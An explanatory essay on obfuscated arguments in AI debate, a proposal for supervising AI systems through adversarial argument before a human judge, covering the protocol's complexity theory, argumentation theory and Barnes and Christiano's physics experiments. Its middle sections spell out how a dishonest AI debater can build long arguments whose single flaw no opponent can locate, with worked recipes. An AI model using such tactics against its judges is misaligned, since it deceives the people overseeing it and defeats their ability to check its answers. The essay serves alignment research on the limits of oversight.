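# Obfuscated arguments and the cost of refutation in adversarial argument

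## Arguments before a judge, and what it costs to refute them

An obfuscated argument is an argument for a false conclusion whose flaw would take more work to find than either side can do. It usually has a great many steps, nearly all of them correct. The opponent may be sure that the conclusion is false but unable to point to the flaw. Barnes and Christiano named the problem in *Debate update* (2020), after finding that people could often produce such arguments in experiments on AI debate. AI debate is a proposal for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors, in which two systems argue and a person decides between them. An auditor or the referee of a very long proof can face the same problem.

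In such a dispute, a claimant puts forward an argument, an opponent tries to refute it, and a judge decides who has won. Without help the judge can check only small steps, such as one sum or one quotation against its source, so the two sides have to reduce the dispute to steps that small. The claimant breaks the claim into smaller claims, called subclaims, that would together establish it. This breakdown is called the decomposition. The opponent disputes one subclaim, the claimant breaks that one down in turn, and they continue until the judge can check what is left. This process is called recursive debate. The honest debater is the one who defends the true answer, and the dishonest debater is the one who defends a false one, regardless of what either believes.

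### Debate as a way of supervising AI

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems on disputes of this kind. People can train a system by scoring its answers, but only while they can tell a good answer from a bad one. A second system could point out flaws in the answers, but its criticism may also be flawed, so somebody has to criticise the criticism, and so on. Continuing this process leads to debate, in which two systems see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Neither system has to lie, since both may give the same answer.

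The whole proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this holds in each setting as a question for experiments, but there is a decent reason to expect it. If a false claim follows from its subclaims, at least one subclaim must be false, and the opponent only needs to point to that one. The debate then follows a single path down a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read in full.

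In their example, Alice says how many prime numbers lie below some enormous number *x*. Testing whether one number is prime is easy, but there are far too many numbers to test them all. So Alice must also say how many primes lie below *x*/2. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They repeat this with the bad half until a single number remains. If *x* has 300 binary digits (about 90 decimal digits), this takes about 300 rounds. The judge only has to do a little addition and subtraction and test that last number. If Alice's original total had been correct, Bob would have had no winning reply.

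### What a limited judge could decide

To work out how far this could go, Irving and colleagues turned to computational complexity theory, the part of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory they demand. The problems are questions with a yes-or-no answer. A computation counts as feasible if it takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Five classes of problem come up in the theory of debate:

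- P is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time.
- NP is the class of problems in which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard.
- coNP is the same with "no" in place of "yes".
- MA, named after Merlin, who supplies a proof, and Arthur, who checks it, is like NP except that the checker may toss coins and may err with a small probability.
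- PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than P, but nearly every specialist believes it is. Debate theorists also represent human judgement as an oracle, an imaginary black box that answers any question of a certain kind in one step, and they count how often a debate has to call on it. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), all earlier theoretical work on debate modelled human judgement this way.

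A judge that is a polynomial-time algorithm can decide the problems in P on its own. If Alice may give it one statement, it can decide those in NP, because her statement can be the proof. If Bob may then reply, the question becomes whether there is a statement by Alice that survives every reply by Bob. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for every" to the question, as in chess, where White has a forced win if there is a move such that for every answer there is a move, and so on. Every problem in PSPACE has this alternating form, with a number of rounds that grows polynomially. So if both sides play optimally, a polynomial-time judge can decide any question in PSPACE by watching a debate.

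The best possible play can be too hard to compute. In the prime-counting game, Bob has to know which half of the range Alice got wrong, and to be sure, he more or less has to count the primes himself. The fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps for numbers of *n* binary digits. For 300 binary digits, that is about 10^45 steps, far too many for any computer.

Irving and colleagues gave their debaters unlimited computing power, listed this assumption among the gaps in the theory, and described the complexity results as analogies. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) states that no AI, however superhuman, is likely to solve the worst cases of NP-hard problems (those at least as hard as everything in NP), let alone PSPACE-hard ones. Barnes and Christiano put the reach of debate between polynomial-time debaters at MA, far below PSPACE.

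The 2018 paper also reports a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the revealed pixels. When given six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When the programs chose the six pixels, the honest program won 88.9% of the time if the dishonest one had to commit to its false digit in advance, and 74.4% if it did not. These results give some support to the paper's central claim, but they show little about how hard it is to find a flaw, because both programs could see the whole image, neither could lie about a pixel, and every game ended after six moves.

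### Three costs

Suppose a sports club's treasurer reports a £40 surplus for the year, backed by 3,000 entries that he added up over a few evenings from slips other people had handed in. The woman who has run the bar for twenty years correctly recognises within a minute that the figure is wrong, because the bar had little business over the winter and the club lost money. The members who must approve the accounts have never run a bar, and they want to see the bad entry. Tracing an entry back to its receipt takes about five minutes, so checking them all would take about 250 hours. She can check thirty in one long evening, which gives her a one in a hundred chance of finding the error if only one entry is wrong. Questioning the treasurer doesn't help, because he doesn't know where the mistake is either.

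The argument took a few evenings to build, and recognizing that its conclusion is false took a minute. Identifying the step that fails, in a way the members can confirm, would take 250 hours. Those 250 hours are the cost of refutation. An argument is obfuscated when refuting it would take more work than either side can do, even though both can tell that its conclusion is false.

A false argument is harder to refute when it is long, and also when one small error is enough to overturn its conclusion. If the treasurer had reported a surplus of £40,000 for a year that ended in a loss, the accounts would have to contain either many bad entries or a few huge ones, and someone checking them could find either kind in an evening. Li and colleagues work through a similar case, a claim that holds if most of the 99 papers in a field are correct and support it. If the claimant counts 66 papers on his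 side and the claim is false, at least 17 of those 66 are bad, so an opponent who checks one at random has about a one-in-four chance of finding a bad one. If he counts only 50, a single bad paper is enough to make the claim false, and the opponent may have to check all 50 to find it.

In 2018, Irving and colleagues came close to identifying the gap between detecting a falsehood and refuting it. They considered letting each debater see the other's internal computations, and remarked that this would make intentional lies "trivial to discover if not to refute". The gap does not arise in their theorem because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can find the flaw in an argument as easily as they can tell that its conclusion is false. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes how, when that power is limited, a dishonest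 debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent fails to find the false one even while knowing that it is there.

Stalling resembles obfuscation but is a different tactic. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) presents an early mathematical model of debate that includes a tactic called distracting evidence, in which the dishonest side makes a plausible but misleading point that takes many rounds to explain away, and the judge runs out of patience. The honest debater in that case has the explanation but not enough time to deliver it. Against an obfuscated argument she has no explanation, so extra speaking time helps only if she can use it to search for one.

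### Attack and defence

Argumentation theory, the study of how arguments support and defeat one another, models disputes quite differently. Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, reduced a dispute to an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments together with a record of which argument attacks which. An attack is only an entry in that record, and the framework leaves out the inner structure of the arguments.

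In his own example, two people whose countries are at war quarrel over who is blocking negotiations. The first says that his government cannot negotiate with one that refuses to recognise it (*p*). The second answers that the first speaker's government refuses recognition too (*q*). The first then adds that the other government is a terrorist government (*r*), which is supposed to justify the refusal. *p* and *q* attack each other, *r* attacks *q*, and nothing attacks *r*.

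A set of arguments defends one of its members if, whenever an argument attacks that member, something in the set attacks that argument. Dung calls a set admissible if no member attacks a member and the set defends them all. The set of *p* and *r* is admissible, because *q* is the only outside attacker and *r* attacks *q*. The set containing only *q* is not admissible, because *q* attacks *p* in return but does not attack *r*. So the first speaker, who made the last argument, wins for now. Whether the other government is a terrorist government makes no difference to this result. An argument is accepted if it survives the attacks under a rule such as this one, and that depends entirely on which arguments and attacks are in the record.

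Obfuscated arguments are awkward for the theory because a framework includes only attacks that someone has already found. A decisive attack on the treasurer's accounts exists, such as "entry 1,742 is wrong", but nobody can write it down because nobody knows which entry is wrong. Without that attack, the accounts stand unattacked. Someone could add "there is a mistake somewhere" instead, but would then have to decide whether such a vague complaint should count as an attack.

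### Who loses when nobody can find the flaw

Argumentation theorists have long studied related questions, such as who bears the burden of proof and how to reason with limited resources, but AI debate researchers have mostly worked separately from them. Irving and colleagues cite no argumentation theory. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* borrows from research on persuasion dialogues but finds Dung's frameworks "less relevant", partly because those frameworks take the structure of arguments as given, while the paper's model needed to connect arguments to facts about the world. Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both trace the theoretical origins of their work to complexity theory.

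Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Augmenting Tractable Fragments of Abstract Argumentation*, say that the central questions about which arguments an argumentation framework accepts are intractable in general, and that efficient methods are known only for special kinds of framework. *Social Reasoning in Machines* (2026), a study of debate among language models, takes from formal argumentation the lesson that truth-seeking in debate is "a tractable computational problem". That is too hopeful if "tractable" has its technical sense.

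Both fields have to deal with disputes that end unresolved. The opponent insists that there is a flaw somewhere, the claimant denies it, and neither can show the judge anything more. In the 2018 form of recursive debate, the opponent has to name a false subclaim and loses if it cannot find one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues later designed a protocol in which the opponent wins if neither side can locate a flaw.

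Barnes and Christiano point out that some honest arguments, like obfuscated ones, are long and would collapse if a few steps were wrong. A judge can hardly tell these from obfuscated arguments, in which almost every step that anyone checks also turns out to be correct. If the opponent loses by default, the judge accepts false conclusions, but if the claimant loses by default, some true conclusions fail because their only available argument is long and fragile. A rule that settles which side loses assigns the burden of proof, and the disagreement is over who should bear it when a flaw probably exists but nobody can find it.

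## How an argument with an unlocatable flaw is built

The error in the treasurer's accounts was accidental, but a debater can make the same kind of argument on purpose. He does not need to know where its flaw is, and he is better off not knowing. The two sides in AI debate would usually be copies of the same system, so his opponent probably knows whatever he knows. Barnes and Christiano worked out a general recipe for such arguments while testing debate on physics questions.

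### The recipe

The claimant starts with an answer to defend, which may be true or false. He looks for a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must give anyone who accepts it a substantial reason to believe the answer, and it must sound like something an honest debater would say. He then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer. When the opponent disputes one of these two statements, the claimant treats it as the new answer to defend and starts again.

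Suppose he has to defend the false statement that a village shrank between 1801 and 1851. He claims that the parish church baptised fewer children in the 1840s than in the 1790s. That would probably be true if the village had shrunk, but it could easily be true of a growing village if many families had left the church for a Methodist chapel. His mistake is in the step from baptisms to population if baptisms did fall, and in the subclaim if they didn't. Nobody has counted the entries in the registers, so when the opponent chooses which to dispute, she can do no better than random guessing, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) puts it.

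If she disputes the baptisms, he can claim that the winter baptisms fell and that winter is a fair guide to the whole year, and she has to guess again. If she disputes the step from baptisms to population, the judge accepts that baptisms fell. If they didn't, the claimant now has a false premise to argue from. After many rounds, he is either defending something true or has collected so many false premises that he can easily support a false conclusion.

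The 50% matters because, when one of the two statements is false and each is equally likely to be the false one, the opponent picks correctly only half the time. Her chance of picking correctly in all ten rounds is about one in a thousand. If the subclaims were 90% likely to be true, she could dispute the other statement every time and would pick correctly in all ten rounds about 35% of the time.

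### An example in formal logic

Barnes and Christiano also give a version that provably has only one flaw. It uses the logician's "implies", written ⇒. The statement A ⇒ F is false only when A is true and F is false, so it is true whenever A is false.

Let F be the false claim, and let A be some statement that is 50% likely to be true. The claimant says:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these prove F. Since F is false, (2) is true if and only if A is false. So exactly one of the two statements is false, and anyone who wants to know which has to find out whether A is true.

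The claimant now has to break down (1) and (2) in turn. He could defend A by claiming B and B ⇒ A, but if A is true and B is false, he adds a flaw to a part of the argument that had none. If he kept doing this with unrelated statements that each had a 50% chance of being true, about a third of the claims at the bottom would be false, and the opponent would soon find one by chance. So Barnes and Christiano have him defend a claim X by picking a statement P and claiming P ⇒ X and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X. Together, these also prove X. If X is true, both are true regardless of P, because an implication with a true conclusion counts as true. If X is false, exactly one of them is false. It is P ⇒ X if P is true, and (P ⇒ X) ⇒ X if P is false.

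Using B to break down (1) and C to break down (2) gives four claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A
- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

The table covers every combination of A, B and C, with F false throughout.

| A | B | C | (1.1) | (1.2) | (2.1) | (2.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | either | true | true | true | **false** | true |
| true | either | false | true | true | true | **false** |
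| false | true | either | **false** | true | true | true |
| false | false | either | true | **false** | true | true |

Each row has exactly one false claim. If A, B and C are independent and each is 50% likely to be true, the false claim is equally likely to be any of the four.

The claimant can repeat this split to any depth. Each new split turns a true claim into two true claims, and a false claim into one true and one false. The number of leaves, the claims at the bottom of the tree, therefore doubles each time, while the number of false ones stays at one. At depth *d*, exactly one of the 2^*d* leaves is false, which at depth 20 is one in 1,048,576.

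If the opponent can settle the statements the claimant used, she can find the flaw without checking a million leaves. Knowing whether A is true tells her which half of the tree contains the flaw. She then needs to settle C if A is true, or B if A is false. At depth 20 she has to settle 20 statements, one at each level. Finding the flaw is therefore exactly as hard as settling those statements, so the claimant has to choose ones that neither side can settle. His own work is light, because he only has to write out the claims along the path she picks.

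Statements that nobody can settle are easy to find, such as "the 10^100th binary digit of pi is a 1". But if F is "17 is divisible by 3", then (2) becomes "if the 10^100th binary digit of pi is a 1, then 17 is divisible by 3", which no judge would take seriously. The general recipe therefore requires subclaims that are relevant and sound honest. The leaves also get longer with every split, so the judge never reaches one that is easy to check. The example proves that a claimant can make the chance of a flaw in any particular leaf as small as he likes, but not that he can do so with claims a judge would take seriously.

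Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, which covers their work from late 2019, describe a counting problem that resembles the prime-counting game but does end in leaves the judge can check. Both debaters know the correct total for a large range and can count small intervals exactly, but they can only estimate the counts for intervals in between, though they do this fairly well. The dishonest debater announces a total that is too high by *k*. He then estimates the count for each half of the range, finds that the two estimates fall short of his total, and adds half the shortfall to each. His figures now add up, and both are too high by about *k*/2. The opponent has the same estimates and can't tell which half to dispute, so she picks one at random, and he spreads the remaining error in the same way. By the time they reach an interval small enough to count, his figure for it is probably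 correct. If eight of 1,048,576 small intervals contain errors, her chance of reaching one of those eight is 1 in 131,072.

### Testing a number and factoring it

The best-known example of an obfuscated argument is about prime numbers. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit product of two very large primes. It is easy to show that this number is not prime but extremely hard to find its two prime factors.

A test can show that a number is not prime without finding a factor. If an odd number N is prime, then dividing 2^(N−1) by N leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2^34 by 35 leaves 9, so 35 is not prime, but the remainder doesn't reveal the factors, 5 and 7. The Miller–Rabin test, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues use in their version of the example, is built on the same idea but is more reliable. For a 617-digit number, it takes a few thousand multiplications, which a computer does almost instantly.

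The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 is prime. He divides the numbers below it into intervals and says that none of them contains a factor. When the opponent disputes an interval, he divides it into smaller ones and makes the same claim about those. Eventually they reach a single number, and the judge can check whether it divides RSA-2048. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a 2024 post, points out that at most two of his intervals can be wrong, because RSA-2048 has only two prime factors. If he stops at the square root, at most one can be wrong, because only the smaller prime lies below it.

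To refute his claim that an interval contains no factor, the opponent has to find a factor in it. Naming the interval he is wrong about is no easier. If he splits the range in two each time and she can reliably pick the half that contains the factor, about a thousand rounds will lead her to the factor itself. So an opponent who could reliably win this debate could also factor the number, and RSA encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. If she picks at random, she is looking for one number among roughly 10^308. Yet both debaters can run the Miller–Rabin test and be confident that the factor exists.

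The same situation can arise whenever someone can prove that a thing exists without being able to find it. Barnes and colleagues describe the general case. One side has a sound argument that some string of digits has a certain property. The other side denies it by dividing all possible strings into groups and claiming that no group contains a string with that property.

It is less clear how common such situations are. In the discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, one reader remarked that the claimant has to spread the chance of error over a great many leaves. This is easy with factors, but it may often be hard, and debaters may be able to recognise when it is hard. Another participant replied that weak forms are common. If the task is to find the best of something, the claimant can offer the best he has found so far, knowing that further work would probably turn up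 something better. In most such cases the opponent can win by doing some of that work, whereas with factoring, extra work gains her nothing until she finds the factor.

Barnes and Christiano don't think the factoring example would cause real trouble for debate either. The honest debater has to defend the test itself, which she does with a lemma and a proof that, given the lemma, the test never wrongly declares a number composite. The proof is fairly short, and she may be able to persuade the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. If so, her opponent's failure to find a mistake is good evidence for her proof, while her failure to find a factor is no evidence for his intervals. The judge could also refuse to accept arguments that depend on factoring.

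The physics arguments that worry Barnes and Christiano have no such giveaway. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes said that they can just be a lot of confusing claims about physics and need not look like cryptography. In mechanics, she might find an argument fishy if it used forces where energy would be simpler. In quantum physics, she said, she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like. Most judges would be in the same position on most questions for which they need debate.

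### What the judge sees

In a realistic case, the judge has an argument that is too long and complicated to follow in full, and the opponent says that it has a flaw but that she can't locate it. The opponent may be honest and facing an obfuscated argument, but a dishonest opponent can say the same about a correct one.

A judge learns little from checking a few steps of a long argument. Suppose an argument has 1,048,576 steps, and the judge thinks it is equally likely to have no false steps or exactly one. If the judge checks 100 steps at random and finds them all correct, the probability that the whole argument is correct rises from 50% to 50.002%.

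The opponent can still put some of what she knows about the argument into numbers. In the logic example, she knows that A and A ⇒ F can't both be true. Barnes and Christiano designed their rules to let her give A a probability of 50% and A ⇒ F a probability of zero if A is true. The judge then has an exact statement of her view that there is a flaw, but no way to tell whether she is right.

An honest claimant with a correct argument could convince the judge by showing that her opponent would have found any flaw in it. She can probably show this for the proof behind the primality test. For other arguments, it may not be true, or she may not know whether it is. She may also know it is true from having worked through hundreds of similar problems, but she cannot lay out that experience step by step for a layperson.

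Barnes and Christiano looked for other signs that might reveal an obfuscated argument. One is that the claimant didn't reach his view through the argument he is presenting. But this is often true of honest experts too. An expert may reach the answer by a shortcut that experience has taught her to trust. To convince the judge, she has to either justify the shortcut or give a longer argument that doesn't use it, and neither is the argument that convinced her.

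A judge also can't identify an obfuscated argument by its length or fragility, because honest arguments can be long and fragile too. When Barnes and Christiano wrote out an honest argument about one physics problem, it had around 30 nodes before they had expanded even half of it. The two sides also assigned similar probabilities to the claims at the bottom, and the widest gap was about 100% against 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect. Even if a judge is 99% sure of each of 60 independent steps, the probability that all 60 are correct is only about 55%.

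### How ordinary tricks differ

Dishonest debaters have many other ways to win. Barnes told Filan that her team thought they had fixed several of these by changing the rules of debate, but that obfuscated arguments would need a completely different approach. The fixes let the honest debater use her knowledge of where the flaw is.

Evasion is the simplest trick. Barnes and colleagues report a debate about ice melting in water in which one debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied. Her opponent didn't want to answer, so he pretended not to understand the question and asked one of his own. To prevent this, the researchers had each side state its claims separately and object to specific claims made by the other side. They then limited the next round to one claim and the objection to it.

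Someone still has to choose that claim, and a judge who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake can't tell which accusation to pursue. Under a later version of the rules, a debater can make the choice by giving up a small part of her score. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is gets those points back when she reaches it and wins. A dishonest debater who keeps giving up points finds no mistake, because there isn't one. But an honest debater who faces an obfuscated argument doesn't know where the mistake is, so she too loses points round after round and almost certainly ends up at a correct step.

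Ambiguity resembles obfuscation more closely. In another debate, the dishonest side argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If "the iceberg" means the ice alone, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the water spill over. If it means the ice and the air together, the displacement doesn't increase. The argument has the same form as the logic example, a claim X and a claim that X implies Y. Here, though, the opponent knows which claim is false under each reading, but whichever claim she disputes, the claimant switches to the reading that makes it true.

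The remedy is cross-examination, in which the opponent asks a saved copy of the claimant, as he was when he made the statement, what he meant. The copy doesn't know which part she will dispute, so it can't choose the convenient reading. If it gives the same answer every time, she knows which part to attack, and if its answers vary, she can show the judge the contradiction. Cross-examination doesn't help against the man with the intervals, because "There is no factor between these two numbers" has only one meaning and he can answer consistently every time.

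A debater can also make a set of true statements that together give a false impression. The rules then let the opponent dispute whether the statements support his answer without disputing the statements themselves. She can do this because she knows what is misleading about them.

Stalling only takes up the honest debater's time. Some questions in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* also only take up her time. She has to reveal a whole list of facts to prove her answer, while her opponent only has to avoid revealing any of them.

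A debater can also make more bad arguments than his opponent has time to answer. If he makes fifty and she needs two minutes to refute each one, she needs an hour and forty minutes. But she can refute any of them, so the judge can let her pick one to decide the whole debate, and she will win in two minutes. If the judge made the same offer to someone facing an obfuscated argument with a million steps, she would almost certainly pick a correct step and lose.

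## The view that such arguments limit what debate can establish

Barnes and Christiano concluded that obfuscated arguments greatly reduce what debate can establish. They had wanted a procedure that would get an AI system to tell people everything it knows. The procedure should favour a correct answer whenever the system could find it efficiently, and should need only a manageable number of human judgements. They had hoped that debate would do this for any answer supported by an argument whose individual steps a person can understand, even if nobody could read the whole argument. The debaters would know the argument well enough to take the judge straight to any flaw.

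An opponent who doesn't know where the flaw is can only search at random. The judge can then trust an argument only if it is short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or if it is robust, meaning its conclusion holds unless many of its steps are wrong. Barnes and Christiano believe many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

### One flaw in a million steps

Suppose an argument has *n* steps, *m* of them are wrong, and someone checks *k* steps at random. Each check misses the flaws with probability 1 − *m*/*n*, so the chance of finding at least one flaw is about

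1 − (1 − *m*/*n*)^*k*

Checking 1,000 random steps of a million-step argument has about a 0.1% chance of finding a flaw if one step is wrong, and over a 99.99% chance if 1% of the steps are wrong. Finding no flaw in 1,000 checks is therefore excellent evidence for a conclusion that holds unless 1% of the steps fail, but almost no evidence for a conclusion that one bad step can overturn. A 95% chance of finding a flaw requires about 300 checks when 1% of the steps are wrong and 950,000 when only one is, even if nobody checks the same step twice.

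Each recursive debate ends at a single step, so checking 1,000 steps of an argument takes 1,000 debates. An opponent who knew where the flaw was would need only one debate to expose it. If she has to guess, the dishonest debater wins about 999,999 debates in a million, and training on the results would hardly discourage him. This is why Barnes and Christiano suspect that debate can only verify arguments that are small compared with the amount of computation used in training. Such arguments may still be too long for an unaided person to check, but debate is no longer the obvious way to check them, because anyone able to check that many steps could have both sides write out their arguments in full and run a checker over them, such as an AI model that has learned to imitate a human judge.

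The calculation assumes that the opponent has no idea where to look, and even modest knowledge would change it greatly. Suppose she has to pick the flawed half of an argument 20 times in a row to narrow about a million steps down to one. If she is right 80% of the time, she reaches the flaw in about one debate in 87, and 260 debates give her a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, if her mistakes in one debate don't carry over to the next. If she is right 50% of the time, she needs about three million debates for the same chance. The case for the limit therefore depends on how close to 50% a dishonest debater can keep her. One reader of *Debate update* noticed that, in a physics example about a ball attached to a pole, the honest debater had spread her doubt evenly over the steps, as someone who knew only that the conclusion was false would have done.

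### From PSPACE to MA

In complexity terms, the loss is large. Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can decide any problem in PSPACE if both debaters play optimally. Barnes and colleagues later found that cross-examination raises this to NEXP, the class of problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

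Cross-examination helps here for much the same reason it helped with the iceberg. Suppose the two sides disagree about the result of a computation that runs for an exponential number of steps and uses more memory than the judge can read. The claimant must say what the memory held halfway through, but he has room only for a vague description, which he can later interpret however he likes. So the opponent asks saved copies of the claimant about single bits of the memory. The copies don't know which half she will dispute, so they must either answer from one fixed record of the computation or contradict each other. She then follows that record to the step where it goes wrong, and the judge checks a few bits.

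Nobody writes this record down, but the opponent has to know it well enough to find one bad step among exponentially many. Both results assume that she has unlimited computing power, which Barnes and Christiano never expected real debaters to have. They had hoped that AI systems would find clever ways to represent such problems and that debaters could unpack these representations for the judge one piece at a time, but they came to think this was too optimistic.

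If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the claimant can write only a polynomially long argument, and the opponent's replies lose most of their value. In a PSPACE debate, an argument that survives the opponent's replies must be sound, because she would have found a winning reply if there were one. When she can't be relied on to find it, the judge has only the written argument and whatever checks the available computing power allows, including random ones. This arrangement, in which one party supplies a proof and a checker who can use randomness verifies it, defines the complexity class MA.

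MA still includes all of NP, and so many problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently. But Irving and colleagues had already held that a judge can reach NP without any debate, by checking a proposed answer. In this analogy, then, a debate between limited debaters gives the judge little more than the ability to use randomness.

### The physics debates

Researchers had known since 2018 that optimal play in a debate could be too hard to compute. Barnes and Christiano then observed that a dishonest debater can often create such a situation in plain language, on an ordinary question, and in a way that is hard to distinguish from honest play.

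Their evidence comes from debates in which two people who understood physics argued before a judge who didn't. The debaters stood in for AI systems that know more than their supervisors. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short problems that take careful thought but little mathematics. One is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Barnes and colleagues wanted judges to pick the correct answer more than 90% of the time after spending at most ten minutes on a debate. Their early free-form debates didn't work reliably even when clever, motivated judges spent about an hour on them.

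The judges caused some of the trouble. Those the team recruited through Positly, an online service, often seemed inattentive or reasoned poorly. The team began to accept only people who answered all five questions on a critical-reasoning test correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong. The team used the physics quiz to ensure that the debate questions, which were much harder, would be difficult for them.

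Other failures led the team to introduce structured rounds, payments for choosing the next topic, and cross-examination. Without the payments, a dishonest debater could return to the same question whenever he was randomly given the choice, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could check. Nobody can save a copy of a person to cross-examine later, so one proposal was to question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement.

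Barnes and Christiano also had to change the scoring. They used a proper scoring rule, under which a debater does best on average by stating the probability he believes. Suppose a claim has a 98% chance of being true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the side that gave the higher probability to the actual outcome won, the dishonest debater would win 98% of the time. Under a proper rule such as the logarithmic one, over 100 such claims, he gains about 0.02 points on the honest debater for each of the 98 that turn out true and loses about 5.3 for each of the two that turn out false, so he finishes about 8.6 points behind.

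Better scoring doesn't help much against an obfuscated argument. If one step in a million is wrong and the honest debater doesn't know which, she can accurately say only that any given step is 99.9999% likely to be correct. The dishonest debater says 100%, and no human judge can tell these apart. Much wider gaps, such as 100% against 96%, were already a problem in the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out as trees. In a tree about three icebergs, only one branch had reached a leaf after more than 20 nodes. Its writer thought that the honest side would probably lose if the judge had to rule on one of the nodes, and that this part of the argument would need rebuilding around all the forces on the iceberg.

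The dishonest trees looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they were studying, and saw no easy way to find the flaws without checking every node.

In an early case, Barnes played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was sure that without friction they had to squirt equally far, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates faster flow to lower pressure, seemed to show that one pipe had higher pressure and so would squirt farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but couldn't find the mistake. The perpetual motion argument might have persuaded a judge anyway. Barnes and colleagues didn't want to rely on that, because the judge would then be weighing two large arguments against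 each other instead of ruling on one small claim.

This case doesn't fit the calculation about random checks well, because the argument from Bernoulli's principle has about five steps and anyone can go through all of them. Barnes got stuck because she couldn't recognise the bad step, though another physicist might have recognised it at once. A reader of *Debate update* asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws in the published examples. The reply was "Not systematically", along with a wish that somebody would run the experiment.

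Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was a slightly strong word for what the team had done. They had come up with a number of these arguments, "eyeballed them", and judged that a person could get good at producing them with practice. This made her pessimistic about debate, but she didn't think the work should necessarily convince anybody else. That seems right, because the examples are good evidence that people who understand a subject can get stuck on a false argument about it, but much weaker evidence that a stronger opponent would get stuck too. The claim that such arguments limit debate depends on the stronger opponent also getting stuck.

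### What experts know but can't argue

The other part of the case is Barnes and Christiano's view that experts can justifiably be 90% confident in far more answers than they can support with an argument at that level. The expert would have to be able to write the argument down in a reasonable time, and a layperson would have to be able to check every step. Debate is built to check reasoning, but people know some things from having seen a great many examples rather than from reasoning them out.

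A physicist might prefer to solve mechanics problems with energy rather than forces because, over hundreds of problems, energy has tended to give her the right answer with less trouble. Her opponent says that in his experience forces work better. To settle this by debate, she would state how well her method did on each half of all the problems she has ever tried. He would dispute one figure, and they would keep splitting the disputed half until they reached a single problem. But neither of them remembers the problems. Barnes told Filan that an AI system would be in the same position with its training data, because a reasonably efficient system keeps the heuristic but not the record of where it worked.

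An expert's concepts also make her arguments short. Without those concepts, the same argument can become so long that she might miss a mistake in it herself. The judge then learns nothing when she fails to find one.

The physics debates rarely involved knowledge that rests only on observation. Barnes and colleagues had trouble with a question about slinkies because videos clearly showed how a slinky behaves, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. They decided to avoid such questions because they didn't expect debate to work when a debater's only reason for a claim is that she has seen it happen. So obfuscated arguments appeared even on questions that suited debate.

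There is some reason to expect AI systems to keep track of their reasoning better than people do. Barnes suggested to Filan that people may lose track of theirs because keeping track has never been very useful to them. Training on debates rewards a system for being able to explain itself, so its reasoning might become more transparent to itself and to its judges. Nobody knows how large this effect would be, and it wouldn't recover training data that the system has already discarded.

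Barnes and Christiano see two ways forward. One is to find a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably find flaws. The other is to stop asking for an argument in each case and find some other reason to trust what a system has learned from data. Barnes illustrated one proposal of the second kind, imitative generalization, with photographs of dogs. If every husky in the training photographs stands on snow, a system may learn that snow means husky. Under the proposal, the system would instead search for written instructions that help people label the training photographs correctly and that people also find plausible. A rule about snow would help with the labeling, but people would rate it implausible because they know that breed is judged by the dog's appearance. People would then use the best instructions to label new photographs, and the system would learn from those labels.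 Barnes said that the team had no version that looked as if it would work.

### Suggestions from readers

Readers of *Debate update* proposed simpler remedies, including having the honest debater start a debate about whether her opponent's argument is of the suspicious kind. The reply described this as the obvious next step. But her suspicion may rest on the same sort of experience as the physicist's preference for energy. She feels that the argument approaches the problem in a messy way, but she can't break that feeling down into steps. The dishonest debater also doesn't need to hide anything from her, because his argument only has to look normal to the judge.

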